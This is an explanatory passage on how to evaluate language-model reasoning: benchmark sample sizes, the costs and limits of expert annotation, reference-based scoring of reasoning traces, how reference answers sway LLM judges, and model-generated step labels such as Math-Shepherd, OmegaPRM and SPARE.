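FrontierMath's hardest tier is also small. Epoch AI kept 43 problems in Tier 4 after its audit, two of them public. Claude Fable 5 solved 36 of the 41 private problems, or 88%. A method suited to small samples gives a range of about 74% to 95% for that score; the simple formula is unreliable with so few items and so high a score. The model scored 87% on the 285 private problems in the easier tiers, with an interval of ±4 percentage points. These two scores are not enough to tell whether Tier 4 is harder for the model.

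Comparisons between two models on the same items are more precise than this suggests, because the items on which they agree cancel out. Suppose two models that each score near 50% take the same 200-item test and disagree on 30 items, with one getting 20 of those right and the other 10. The gap is 5 points. The interval around that gap is ±5.3, compared with about ±10 if the models had taken separate tests of that size. Even ±5.3 is slightly too wide to show that the first model is better.

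Adding items doesn't remove the error that wrong references introduce into a score, so a team with a fixed budget has to choose between more items and more accurate ones. Say it has 600 hours. It could write 600 items at one hour each, with 10% wrong answers, or write, re-solve and adjudicate 200 items at three hours each, with 2% wrong. A model that solves 90% of the problems and never matches a wrong answer would score about 81% ± 3 on the large set and 88% ± 4.5 on the small one. Only the second interval contains the true 90%. The choice matters less for weak models, since they would fail most of the faulty items anyway.

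### What money can't fix

Experts appear plentiful overall, but few may be qualified for a particular problem. According to a report from The Verge, excerpted on beSpacific, about 30,000 professionals work through Mercor each week, and Scale AI claims more than 700,000 people with advanced degrees. A recruiter told Fast Company Middle East that the bar for some software roles is now so high that firms look for named individuals. The pool is even smaller in research mathematics. Epoch AI runs a separate collection of unsolved problems, and contributors estimate on its *FrontierMath* page that as few as two to four mathematicians have seriously attempted some of them. ProcessBench's voting rule can require five experts per solution, which may be more than exist for such a problem.

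Higher pay can draw those few people away from other work, but it can't produce more of them within the life of a project or keep them fresh through a long proof. The longest response in Hard2Verify took up to four hours. The 52 annotators averaged under ten hours each, so they probably did not tire over the whole project, but they had little time to get used to the rules.

It is hard to notice when an annotator's work declines during a short project. To catch this, Lightman and colleagues included 10 to 20 problems with known labels in each round. Ten Hard2Verify proofs with known labels would take 15 hours at 90 minutes each, which is more than the average annotator worked on the whole project. Pandit and colleagues instead reviewed every label three times.

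The finished set also stays useful for only a short time. The paper that introduced Humanity's Last Exam, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and contributors, notes that models already score above 90% on popular benchmarks such as MMLU. FrontierMath dates from 2024, and by mid-2026 the leading model had solved all but about 37 of the 285 private problems in its first three tiers. Problems that all the best models solve no longer help to compare them, so the useful part of the set has shrunk to the few that remain, some of which may still be faulty.

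Step labels go out of date in a different way, because they describe the mistakes of particular models. Pandit and colleagues found that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all had the least trouble catching errors in proofs by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three at writing proofs. Labels on an old model's solutions will therefore tend to overstate how well a judge can check a newer model's. A team that wants current labels has to pay for them again with each generation of models, even if the problems stay the same.

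### Whether attention runs out before money

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues think the price of annotation is a smaller problem than the difficulty of checking the reasoning. They argue that as tasks move from school arithmetic to olympiads, verifying the steps "becomes exponentially harder than generating the final answer". Annotators eventually can't tell a subtle error from a valid step they haven't seen before. A process reward model trained on their labels will then penalise sound reasoning that was beyond the annotators, which limits the models trained with it to human-level reasoning. They call this a limit of "cognitive scalability".

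Part of this is clearly right, since agreement among ProcessBench's first three annotators on flawed solutions fell from 67% to 48% as the problems got harder. But nothing in that decline suggests that difficulty grows exponentially, and Zheng, Zhu and colleagues offer no measurement of their own. The comparison with "generating the final answer" is also a little unfair, since someone can guess an answer correctly without the reasoning needed to judge a proof.

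The main objection is that checking is often easier than solving. Multiplying six primes together takes only a calculator, but finding them from their 32-digit product is much harder. Pandit and colleagues tested the idea on proofs by having three models judge their own solutions. The share of steps a model judged correctly on a problem was almost always higher than the share it had got right when solving it. They take this as a hopeful sign that judges may not need to be as strong as the models they check.

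The test is weaker than it looks. A judge that approves every step will agree with the annotators only on the steps that were right, so its share of agreement will equal the share of correct steps. A judge that catches a few errors will do better, as long as it doesn't reject too many sound steps. The result shows that the models noticed some of their own mistakes. Elsewhere, Pandit and colleagues find that models better at solving hard problems also tend to rank higher as judges, and suggest that some solving ability may be necessary for checking.

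Hard2Verify annotators took an average of 90 minutes to grade one proof. Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad get the same time per problem, with four and a half hours for three problems. Grading was still the easier job, since contestants are exceptional and many of them fail. But even with an official solution to consult, the annotators don't seem to have saved much time by grading a proof instead of writing one.

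Tools like those Hard2Verify's annotators had can speed up checking, but choosing problems whose solutions nobody has to read saves more effort. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, the organisation's collection of unsolved problems lets it test models at scale without anyone reading an AI-written proof each time. As with a reference answer, experts put in the work once per problem, however many attempts are tested. The drawback is that questions that can only be settled by an argument are hard to include.

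Whether experts' time or money runs out first seems to depend on the field. Mercor reportedly pays out $1.5 million a day, which at $85 an hour would buy roughly 17,000 hours of work, so the 11,000 hours needed for 40,000 step labels are less than one day's worth. Enough people can mark olympiad proofs for a large company to buy as many labels as it wants, though a university group would run out of money long before it ran out of mathematicians to hire. For a problem that only three people understand, the survey's argument holds, and a bigger budget would change little.

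Zheng, Zhu and colleagues propose that people manage automatic tools, such as code interpreters and formal proof checkers, instead of labelling steps directly. People would then check that the work matches what the question intended, which the researchers consider more intuitive than checking that it is correct. The P-FOLIO audit gives some reason for doubt. Nearly half of the steps that the solver finally rejected had a bad translation or a faulty formal premise. Ansari and Liza had to find these errors by comparing the English with the logic by hand, which also requires someone who can read both.

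## Scoring a model's reasoning against a reference

Most teams automate the comparison between reference chains and model-written traces to avoid paying people to score every new model. The simplest methods count shared words, while the most elaborate ask a language model to look for each reference step in the trace.

### Counting shared words

ROUGE-L is a standard score for comparing two texts. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both, allowing gaps, and computes

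score = 2 × words in the shared sequence / (words in the reference + words in the trace)

In the library problem, where 16 of 64 books are on loan, one reference step is "1/4 of the books are on loan". If a model incorrectly writes "1/4 of the books are not on loan", all seven reference words match in order and the score is 2 × 7 / (7 + 8) = 0.93. If it correctly writes "Borrowers have 16 of 64, or one in four", only "of" matches and the score is 2 × 1 / (7 + 9) = 0.13.

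Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, tested whether such scores detect errors. They damaged half of a set of correct solutions, for example by removing a step or changing a number, and checked how well each score separated the damaged solutions from the intact ones. On a scale from 0 (no separation) to 1 (perfect separation), ROUGE-L reached 0.16 on MATH, while their own scores reached about 0.94. On GSM8K solutions with real model errors marked by people, their best score reached only 0.64 and ROUGE-L 0.25. Planted errors seem much easier to detect than natural ones. These tests compared each solution with the wording of the problem, so they needed no reference chain.

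Newer scores such as BERTScore compare words by meaning and so recognise some paraphrases. They still don't measure whether an argument holds, and they did little better than ROUGE-L in the medical test described below.

### Matching steps

A program can compare steps instead of words by using a language model to turn each step into a vector, so that the cosine between two vectors is close to 1 when the steps are similar. To find missing steps, Golovneva and colleagues match each reference step to the most similar step in the trace and rescale the cosine to run from 0 to 1. The trace's score is the lowest of these values. If the best matches for three reference steps have cosines of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the rescaled values are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, so the trace scores 0.60.

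It is hard to set a score below which a step counts as missing. Golovneva and colleagues found that no fixed cut-off worked across datasets. For example, a cut-off of about 0.95 on one of their scores detects repeated steps in EntailmentBank but would flag almost every solution in a set of common-sense questions, including the intact ones.

*Beyond Final Answers* (2026), which covers problems with images, pairs each step of the trace with at most one reference step and ignores pairs below a similarity threshold. It then computes

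- precision = matched pairs / steps in the trace
- recall = matched pairs / steps in the reference
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A six-step trace that matches three of four reference steps has a precision of 0.50, a recall of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.60. A second version of the score is also lower when the matched steps are out of order. If the three matches are at positions 1, 4 and 2 in the trace, at most two are in the right order, so two thirds count as ordered.

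One-to-one pairing penalises a model for dividing its work into steps differently from the reference. The library derivation has separate steps for 16/64 and 1/4. A model that writes "16/64, or 1/4, of the books are on loan" has done both steps, but its single step can match only one of them, so its recall falls to 2/3.

*MME-CoT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 837 reasoning questions about images, avoids this by asking GPT-4o whether each reference step occurs anywhere in the response. Its definition of precision is also more generous, since GPT-4o splits the response into steps and accepts any that appear in the reference or are sound in their own right. A valid step that no annotator thought of therefore doesn't lower precision, though leaving out a reference step still lowers recall. *THINK-Bench* (2025) similarly tells its judge, for text problems, to accept different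 wording if the idea is the same and the key numbers and equations agree.

If a reference solution forms a simple graph, as in an arithmetic word problem where each quantity follows from earlier ones, a program can compare it with the graph of the model's solution without using a language model. Lee and Hockenmaier doubt that this method extends to common-sense questions or harder mathematics, which have no straightforward graph.

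### ReasoningMath-Plus

These scores treat every step alike, but an early error can invalidate the later steps that depend on it. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, designed a score that penalises early errors more heavily. They tested it on ReasoningMath-Plus, their set of 150 puzzle-like mathematics problems. Each problem comes with an answer, a full solution and a "reasoning skeleton" of 2 to 10 statements meant to be necessary for any solution.

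The score is called HCRS, for Hazard-aware Chain-based Rule Score. A judge, Gemini 3 Pro, checks each step of a trace against the skeleton and marks it valid or invalid. A fixed formula then turns the marks into a score out of 10:

- The base score is 10 × valid steps / all steps.
- The length deduction is 4 × r × e^r, where r is the difference between the trace's length and the reference length, divided by the reference length. Traces that are too short lose 1.5 times as much, and the maximum deduction is 3.
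- The early-error deduction is 5 × (1 − H(t − 1)/H_max), where t is the position of the first invalid step. H(t) is the cumulative rate, up to step t, at which the tested models made their first error, and H_max is its maximum. An error in step 1 costs the full 5 points, and one after step 25 costs nothing.

For a reference length of five steps, the formula gives these results:

| Trace | Base | Length deduction | Early-error deduction | HCRS |
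|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps, all valid | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 steps, all valid | 10 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| 5 steps, only step 1 invalid | 8 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 10 steps, only step 1 invalid | 9 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The second row is a problem because Zheng, Zhai and colleagues' formula deducts three points from a sound trace for being long, even though they write that longer traces are acceptable and that a skeleton does not prescribe how a model should write its reasoning.

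In the main results, the 14 tested models each lost roughly 2.7 to 3.2 points to the two deductions, and the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 4.89. These losses don't show how much of the reasoning was faulty, because a sound but wordy trace can lose 3 points through length alone.

The finding on lucky guesses is stronger. Of the 996 traces with a correct final answer, 66 (6.6%) scored 3 or less. Length alone can't lower a score below 7, so the judge must have rejected at least one step in each of these traces. Some may contain only a single harmless early mistake, as in the last row of the table.

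To check the scores, three annotators with degrees in mathematics or a related field marked the traces by hand. They awarded up to 7 points for covering the skeleton and 3 for the right answer, then deducted up to a point each for redundancy, an early error and a lack of rigour. Measured by a kappa that counts larger disagreements more heavily, the skeleton-based HCRS agreed with the annotators less (0.436) than the same judge did when given only the problem and the reference answer (0.608). This is surprising because the annotators were also counting skeleton steps.

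Zheng, Zhai and colleagues suggest that a judge without the skeleton is more willing to accept valid alternative routes, as people are. HCRS's deductions could also explain part of the gap, since they are much larger than the annotators' and kappa counts a consistent difference in scores as disagreement. But they can't easily explain all of it, because the judge without the skeleton also did better on measures that depend only on how the traces rank.

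One of the published examples has a wrong reference answer. The solver must combine 78, 2, 13, 91, 1 and 30 to make 6, earning 1 point for each addition or subtraction, 2 for each multiplication or division, and 6 for reaching the target. The stored solution, (78 / 2 / 13) + (91 − 1) / 30, scores 14, which is the maximum according to the accompanying explanation. But (78 × 2 + 13 × 30) / 91 × 1 also equals 6 and scores 15, with four multiplications or divisions and one addition. A model that found this solution would follow the skeleton of favouring high-scoring operations, searching the combinations and verifying the result, but its final answer would still count as wrong.

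### MedThink-Bench

*Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test, in medicine, of judges that see expert reasoning. Its 500 questions come from ten public datasets and need several steps of reasoning. Two physicians independently annotated the reasoning for each question, and a third settled any disagreement.

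The judge, GPT-4o-mini, receives the question, the model's whole explanation and one of the physicians' steps, and decides whether the explanation supports that step. It repeats this for every step:

score = physicians' steps that the explanation supports / all the physicians' steps

In one case from the preprint by Zhou and colleagues, a 62-year-old man who has been in hospital for a week after a stroke develops a fever and a cough with pus, and an X-ray shows a new area of infection in one lung. The task is to name the most likely microorganism. The physicians' reasoning has three steps: the blood count and fever suggest a bacterial infection, the timing suggests that he caught pneumonia in hospital, and *Staphylococcus aureus* is the most common cause in patients like him. Llama-3.3-70B's response included the first two steps but named *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, so it scored 2/3.

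This gives the model credit for the part it got right, which scoring only the answer would not. But the model also described a white cell count of 8,900 as slightly elevated, when it is normal. The formula has no penalty for false statements, so this mistake did not lower the score. The reference's last step is also weak, because it applies a rule for "early-onset" pneumonia, while doctors usually call a case late-onset from about the fifth day in hospital.

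Zhou and colleagues had ten medical professionals score explanations from 12 models and compared their scores with the automatic ones. A correlation of 1 between the two sets of scores would mean that they rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they are unrelated.

| Scoring method | Average score, lowest to highest model | Correlation with the professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Medical professionals | 0.45 to 0.76 | |
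| Judge with the physicians' steps | 0.48 to 0.77 | 0.68 to 0.87 |
| Judge without them | 0.82 to 0.91 | 0.01 to 0.27 |
| Word and text similarity | varies by method | −0.17 to 0.45 |

Without the physicians' steps, the judge had to estimate how many steps a question needed and count how many the explanation contained. It gave every model a high score, and its ranking of the models was almost unrelated to the professionals' ranking.

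The judge's strong result with the steps is harder to interpret because the paper describes the professionals' task in two ways. In one passage they decide for themselves which steps a question needs, and in another they check whether each stored step is present. If they used the stored steps, they and the judge worked from the same list, which would explain some of their agreement.

The professionals needed about 62 hours for a job that took the judge 52 minutes and cost 80 cents in fees. A judge still has to be reasonably capable, even when it is given the steps. On explanations by Llama-3.3-70B, larger judges gave average scores between 0.52 and 0.55, while three small Llama judges gave between 0.70 and 0.89. GPT-4o-mini also made mistakes, in one case giving credit for a line of thought that the model being scored had considered and later rejected.

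A model with a high reasoning score can also have low answer accuracy. MedGemma-27B had the best reasoning score but answered 38% of the questions correctly, while OpenAI's o3 answered 69% correctly and scored lower on reasoning. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to wrong answers with partly valid reasoning and right answers with flawed reasoning. The formula may also favour models that write more, since every extra sentence is another chance to cover one of the physicians' steps.

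### When a sound solution differs from the reference

All these methods can mark down a correct solution that differs from the reference. For example, to count the three-digit numbers ab5 that are divisible by 3, the reference solution lists the possible values of a + b, while the model's shorter solution uses remainders. If the reference has three steps, including the final answer, and the model matches only the final answer, its recall is 1/3 even though its solution is correct.

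One remedy is to store several references and score a trace against the one it matches best. Jiang and colleagues required their annotators to record every method for a problem. With both ab5 solutions stored, the model's recall would be 3/3. Extra references also help with proofs, which olympiad markers grade from 0 to 7. *RefGrader* (2025) found that a judge that graded in a single pass was too generous to weak proofs, and that a multi-step workflow with a set of candidate solutions did substantially better. However, few alternative solutions are recorded for the hardest problems.

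Storing only the key steps leaves models free to fill in the rest, but it works only if those steps are necessary. A skeleton for the ab5 problem that included "list the possible values of a + b" would still reject the shorter solution. Making the steps more general avoids this, but they may then fit almost any attempt. In the number puzzle, one skeleton step is to enumerate or derive combinations of operations, and a poor solution could satisfy that as easily as a good one.

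A marking scheme, or rubric, awards points for what a solution achieves, such as proving an intermediate result, so it can give partial credit to different approaches. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that without a reference solution or a marking scheme, a judge struggles to tell how far a proof has progressed. In the 20 cases with the largest disagreements, all at least four points, 80% of the proofs were polished but had fundamental logical errors. Models can also write the schemes. With two sets of model-written schemes, the judge's grades were within one point of the experts' about 70% of the time.

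Writing a good marking scheme usually requires a solution. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) acknowledges that its grading method needs both a solution and a marking scheme. That is reasonable for competitions, where the organisers prepare them anyway, but a new theorem has no marking scheme.

The remaining option is a judge with no reference. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), for example, one prompt gives the judge only a problem and a proof and asks for a score from 0 to 7 with a list of errors. Such a judge can't favour a reference's method, but it has to understand the problem by itself. Jiang and colleagues object that a judge can't fairly assess reasoning on a question it couldn't solve.

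The medical and mathematical results above seem to conflict. Removing the expert steps made the medical judge much worse but improved agreement on ReasoningMath-Plus. A likely reason is that the medical judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small model, while the mathematical judge was the much stronger Gemini 3 Pro. Both still had the reference answer, which creates a separate problem.

### What a reference answer does to a judge

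A judge that has the reference answer can skip the argument and check only whether the conclusion matches. *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, by Yeadon and colleagues, measures how much judges rely on this shortcut, using physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The team selected 99 text-only questions that have an exact answer and require several steps of reasoning. It set aside nine for a pilot and dropped 11 more during labelling, mostly because they were ill-posed or had several defensible answers. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote solutions to the remaining 79, giving 237 traces. The team also judged 16 of the 99 stored answers to be wrong or unphysical, and used corrected answers for the 14 affected questions that it kept.

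In the pilot, six annotators labelled the same 18 traces. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct, but only 43% of the time on the exact faulty step. Physicists then labelled 174 of the 237 traces in the main set. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 labelled all 237, GPT-5.5 argued against its labels, and Claude gave a final verdict after seeing GPT-5.5's own labels. The lead author combined the two sets of labels, settling disagreements without knowing which side had proposed each label. When the physicists and the models both named a faulty step, they chose the same one 51% of the time, compared with 15% by chance.

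The final labels divide the traces into three groups: 130 with a right answer and sound reasoning, 83 with a wrong answer, and 24 with a right answer but an error in the reasoning. About one in six of the 154 correct answers therefore came with flawed reasoning.

Most of these flaws were minor. Eight were in an abandoned approach or were later repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation errors that didn't change the result. The argument for the answer itself failed in only two traces. The question for one of them asked, in part, whether a certain property of a violin goes up or down when the player fits a mute. The correct answer was "down" because the mute adds mass, which lowers a resonance frequency. The model also answered "down", but because an amplitude decreases, which is a different property.

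Eight judges, from Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5, then checked the traces for errors, with different amounts of help. Balanced accuracy averages the share of flawed traces a judge flags and the share of sound traces it passes, so guessing gives 0.5.

| What the judge saw | Balanced accuracy | Flawed traces where it named the right step |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and trace | 0.637 | 26% |
| The same, with an answer marked "unverified" | 0.712 | 29% |
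| The same, with an answer marked "known correct" | 0.796 | 38% |
| The correct answer, revealed after a first verdict | 0.783 | 42% |

The judges' large apparent gain from seeing the reference answer came mostly on traces with wrong answers, where the share they flagged rose by 30 percentage points on average. On the 24 traces with an error hidden behind a correct answer, the share fell by 8 points, with a 95% interval from −20 to +3. The results therefore give no evidence that the reference answer helped judges find such errors, even though the prompt warned them that a right answer can follow from a false step.

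The overall score can be misleading because a program can do well on it without reading any reasoning. If the program flags a trace whenever the final answer differs from the reference, it catches all 83 wrong answers, misses all 24 hidden errors and passes all 130 sound traces. Its balanced accuracy is (83/107 + 130/130) / 2 = 0.888, well above the judges' average.

Yeadon and colleagues then gave seven of the judges false reference answers, still marked "known correct", and left the traces unchanged. When the false answer matched a trace's own wrong conclusion, the share of traces that judges flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true answer and 39 points lower than with no answer. In 177 cases, a judge had located the exact error without any answer. Judges passed the trace in only 2 of these cases when given the true answer, but in 98 when given the matching false answer.

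A false reference answer also led judges to flag sound traces that it contradicted, raising the share flagged by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the judge blamed a step in the middle of reasoning that the labels counted as sound. Strong judges were no less susceptible. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of the wrong-answer traces when it had no reference and 19% when it had a false reference that matched the trace's answer.

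Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that trusting a correct reference is reasonable. But benchmarks contain wrong references, and when a judge is given the answer, its score reflects both how well it checks reasoning and how well it compares two answers. Their paper recommends that teams also test judges without the answer, report results separately for traces with right and wrong answers, and check whether judges find the correct step. Swapping in a false answer is another test that takes little extra work.

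The experiment tested only reference answers, not full reference chains. A chain lets the judge compare each step with a reference, so it might expose errors that a matching answer hides. It could also mislead the judge in the same way. Yeadon and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges given a deliberately false reference solution marked correct physics as wrong.

### How strong a judge must be

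Proofs often have no short answer to compare, and recent work examines how capable a judge must be to grade them without a reference. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi et al., 2026) compares GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open models on olympiad-level proofs that experts had graded. Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models were up to 25 points less consistent, that is, less likely to give the same verdict on the same proof three times in a row.

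The smaller models' main weakness was accepting flawed proofs. Sometimes they repeated the faulty reasoning and approved it, and sometimes they supplied a missing argument without identifying the gap in the proof. One of the better prompts used this second tendency by instructing the judge to repair the proof and reject it if the repair was substantial.

The prompt mattered as much as the model's size. A strict step-by-step prompt lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 27 points because the model began rejecting correct proofs. Naik and colleagues combined 12 verdicts from eight prompts and accepted a proof if at least eight verdicts were favourable. On one set of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2%, slightly above the frontier models. The gain is more convincing because the prompts were tuned on another model.

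A reference can also make up for a weaker judge. When *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) gave judges a reference solution and asked only for a pass or fail, the accuracy gap between cheap and frontier judges disappeared, presumably because the cheap ones no longer had to work out a solution themselves.

Research mathematics is much harder to check. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) has a model rewrite a proof as short blocks, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and check each block separately. On the olympiad-style proofs in Hard2Verify, this method and an ordinary judge each found around 90% of the faulty steps after eight attempts, but the block method raised 28% fewer false alarms.

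They also collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected an error. With GPT-5.4 mini as the judge, both methods missed about 40% of the known errors even after eight attempts. The judges also raised several objections per paper that matched no known error, but some of these may have pointed to real mistakes that the authors never reported.

A stronger judge, GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort, checked 16 AI-written proofs of research problems in which referees had found 24 errors. In a single run, the block method found 66% of the errors and an ordinary judge found 54%, with about three quarters of the objections justified in each case. With more attempts, the block method still found only 71%. Barkallah and colleagues had kept only proofs on which the referees agreed, so more typical research proofs might be harder to judge.

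## Producing references and step labels with models

Labelling 4,000 ten-step solutions at the pace of the Hard2Verify annotators would take about 11,000 hours of expert time. In *SPARE*, Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych (2025) timed one automatic method at about 40 seconds per solution on eight graphics cards. At that speed, 4,000 solutions would take under two days. The comparison favours the automatic method, because it was timed on solutions to MATH problems, which are much easier than Hard2Verify's olympiad proofs. Still, the gap is wide enough that many research groups now produce reference chains and step labels with models and accept some errors.

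### Keeping the solutions that reach the right answer

The simplest method needs only problems with reference answers. A model writes many solutions to each problem, and a program compares each final answer with the reference. Solutions with matching answers become reference chains or training examples, and the program discards the rest.

The program ignores the reasoning, so it accepts flawed solutions that have the right answer. ProcessBench's annotators found a mistake in over half of the Omni-MATH solutions with correct answers. Zheng and colleagues found that none of the models that wrote the solutions made such mistakes at a notably higher rate than the others, so switching between them would not have helped much.

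Multiple-choice questions make the problem worse. Suppose a model can work out a four-option question in 20 attempts out of 100 and guesses in the other 80. It will guess right about 20 times, so about half of the solutions with correct answers will be guesses accompanied by an argument.

The method also favours easy problems. If a model writes 16 solutions per problem, it produces about 14 references for a problem it solves 90% of the time, but has a 72% chance of producing none for a problem it solves 2% of the time.

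In *DAG-Math*, Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026) added a check on the structure of the solution. They asked two strong models, o4-mini and Qwen3-235B, for solutions in which each step has a conclusion, a list of the earlier steps it relies on, and a justification. For an equation containing log(x − 1), for example, one step has the conclusion x > 1, relies on the equation, and is justified by the fact that a logarithm needs a positive argument. The models wrote all the conclusions first, then the links between them, and finally the justifications, because a program or a judge can check a fixed list of conclusions more easily.

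Zhang and colleagues call a solution "gold-standard" if it follows this format, reaches the reference answer and is "logically closed", meaning every step except the last supports some later step. They collected 2,894 such solutions to Omni-MATH problems, none written by a person.

Closure rules out padding and abandoned approaches, but it doesn't test whether a step is valid. In this format, the conclusions of the flawed library solution are that 16/64 of the books are on loan, that this equals 1/4 (by cancelling the 6s), and that 3/4 are on the shelves. Each step supports the next and the answer is right, so the solution is logically closed. Checking the conclusions wouldn't reveal the error, because they are all true and the fault is in the justification for the second.

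People reviewed a random sample of 50 solutions and passed 49. That is reassuring, but with a sample this small, the error rate could plausibly be from 0.4% to about 10%, or roughly 10 to 300 faulty solutions in the whole set.

The problems are also fairly easy. Zhang and colleagues used only those rated below 6 on Omni-MATH's difficulty scale of 1 to 10, so that the models could solve them. Requiring closure probably skews a set further towards easy problems. On a 2025 competition, Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended thinking reached the right answer in 52.4% of its attempts, but only 17.0% of all attempts were both correct and logically closed. These had the smallest graphs, which Zhang and colleagues associate with easier problems.

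### Labelling a step by where it leads

Models can also label the steps of existing solutions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, define a good step as one from which a model can still reach the right answer. They compute a rollout label as follows:

1. Take a model's solution to a problem that has a reference answer, and cut it off after the step in question.
2. Have a model, called the completer, finish the solution several times from that point.
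3. Compare each final answer with the reference answer.
4. Record the share of right answers as the soft label. The hard label is 1 if at least one answer is right and 0 otherwise.

If 3 of 8 continuations reach the reference answer, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1.

The hard label counts a step as correct if at least one continuation from it reaches the right answer, so it can pass faulty steps. Suppose a step contains an arithmetic slip that the completer corrects in 10% of continuations. With eight continuations, the chance that at least one recovers is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. The label can also mark a sound step as wrong if the rest of the problem is too hard for the completer. The next table uses a 10% chance of recovering from a faulty step and a 30% chance of finishing correctly from a sound one.

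| Continuations per step | Faulty step labelled correct | Sound step labelled incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 24% |
| 8 | 57% | 6% |
| 16 | 81% | 0.3% |

Extra continuations therefore protect sound steps at the cost of passing more faulty ones.

Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps from GSM8K solutions by hand and compared the results with the hard labels. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four continuations, 86% of the labels matched. The hard labels became less accurate as they added continuations, which they attribute to faulty steps being marked correct. The soft labels moved closer to the human ones. Reward models trained on either kind performed about equally well, so the team used hard labels, which were simpler to train on.

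The 86% probably overstates the quality of the labels that Wang and colleagues trained on. They made those labels with a 7-billion-parameter completer, although they found that larger completers give better ones. The completer also did much worse on questions missing from its training data, so they conclude that it should be trained on the questions first. That is acceptable for training data but awkward for a new benchmark, whose problems are useful because models haven't seen them.

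Sampling more continuations would not reveal the error of cancelling the 6s, because nearly every continuation from "1/4 of the books are on loan" will reach 3/4.

### Finding the first error with fewer continuations

Labelling every step of a 16-step solution takes 128 continuations at eight per step. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, use fewer by searching only for the first error. Their program, OmegaPRM, uses binary search, which halves the steps left to search at each stage.

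In an eight-step solution with a wrong answer, for example, the program first tests the point after step 4. If two of eight continuations from there reach the correct answer, it treats the first four steps as correct and tests the point after step 6. If four succeed there, it tests the point after step 7. If none succeed, step 7 is the first error. The search has used 24 continuations instead of the 64 needed to test after every step.

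The search works only if a successful continuation means that every step before it is correct. Suppose step 3 is faulty but one continuation from step 4 still reaches the right answer. The program then moves to the second half of the solution and never returns to step 3. It will report a later step as the first error, or none, and label step 3 as correct.

OmegaPRM also reuses its continuations. Each one is a complete solution, so the program can search a wrong one for its own first error, and the results form a tree of solutions that share their opening steps. To choose which continuation to search next, the program computes

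priority = 0.5^(1 − s) × 0.9^(length/500)

where s is the share of continuations that succeeded from the same starting point and the length is in tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. A continuation of 250 tokens from a point where seven of eight succeeded has a priority of 0.87, while one of 1,000 tokens from a point where two of eight succeeded has 0.48. A separate term raises the priority of starting points that the program has rarely visited.

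The formula favours mistakes that the model usually avoids. Luo and colleagues expect a reward model to learn the most from these mistakes, and Lightman and colleagues chose convincing wrong answers for PRM800K for a similar reason.

With the same computing budget, OmegaPRM produced 15 million labels and the step-by-step method produced 200,000. Luo and colleagues trained on a random 1.5 million of OmegaPRM's labels. They split each solution into about 16 pieces by length instead of at line breaks, because they suspected that a reward model doesn't need complete thoughts to learn from. A person would struggle to check such labels, since some may cover half a sentence.

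### Comparing each step with a worked solution

Rollouts use only the reference answer from a stored solution, while SPARE, by Rizvi and colleagues, uses the whole solution. A model receives the problem, the reference solution and the solution it has to mark, along with five worked examples of marking. For each step it marks, it lists the related parts of the reference, the problem and the other steps, explains its judgement, and labels the step correct or incorrect, all in a single response.

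SPARE can check a single step against several reference steps, which a program that pairs steps one to one cannot do. About a fifth of the steps that Rizvi and colleagues labelled by hand needed this kind of comparison.

SPARE and rollout labeling were both checked against human step labels on 30 GSM8K solutions and 56 MATH solutions, using an 8-billion-parameter model. SPARE's labels matched the human ones on 87.5% of GSM8K steps and 76.2% of MATH steps, compared with 87.3% and 76.4% for rollout labels. SPARE processed 2.3 times fewer tokens.

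The two methods tended to make opposite mistakes. SPARE accepted more than 80% of the sound steps, and more than 80% of the steps it rejected were faulty, so its main weakness was accepting faulty steps. Rollouts caught more than 80% of the faulty steps but rejected more of the sound ones than SPARE did, presumably because a small model often can't complete a MATH solution even when the steps so far are sound.

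SPARE is efficient, but it needs a full reference solution for every problem. Rizvi and colleagues assumed their references were correct and left tests with faulty ones for later. They expect an error in a reference to affect only the steps that correspond to it. Audits of expert-written references have found enough bad steps that this expectation needs testing.

### Computing every step with code

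A program that calculates each step won't make arithmetic errors. *FinChain* (Xie, Orel and colleagues, 2025) contains 290 problem templates, five for each of 58 finance topics. Each template is a problem with blanks for names and numbers, plus Python code that computes every intermediate result and the answer.

For example, the code might fill the blanks in a compound-interest template with $2,000, 5% a year and three years. It would then compute a growth factor of 1.05³ = 1.157625, a final balance of $2,315.25 and interest of $315.25, and write each out as a step. Changing the numbers produces a new problem and reference chain with almost no extra work. A model can't have memorised that exact problem, though it may have learned the type.

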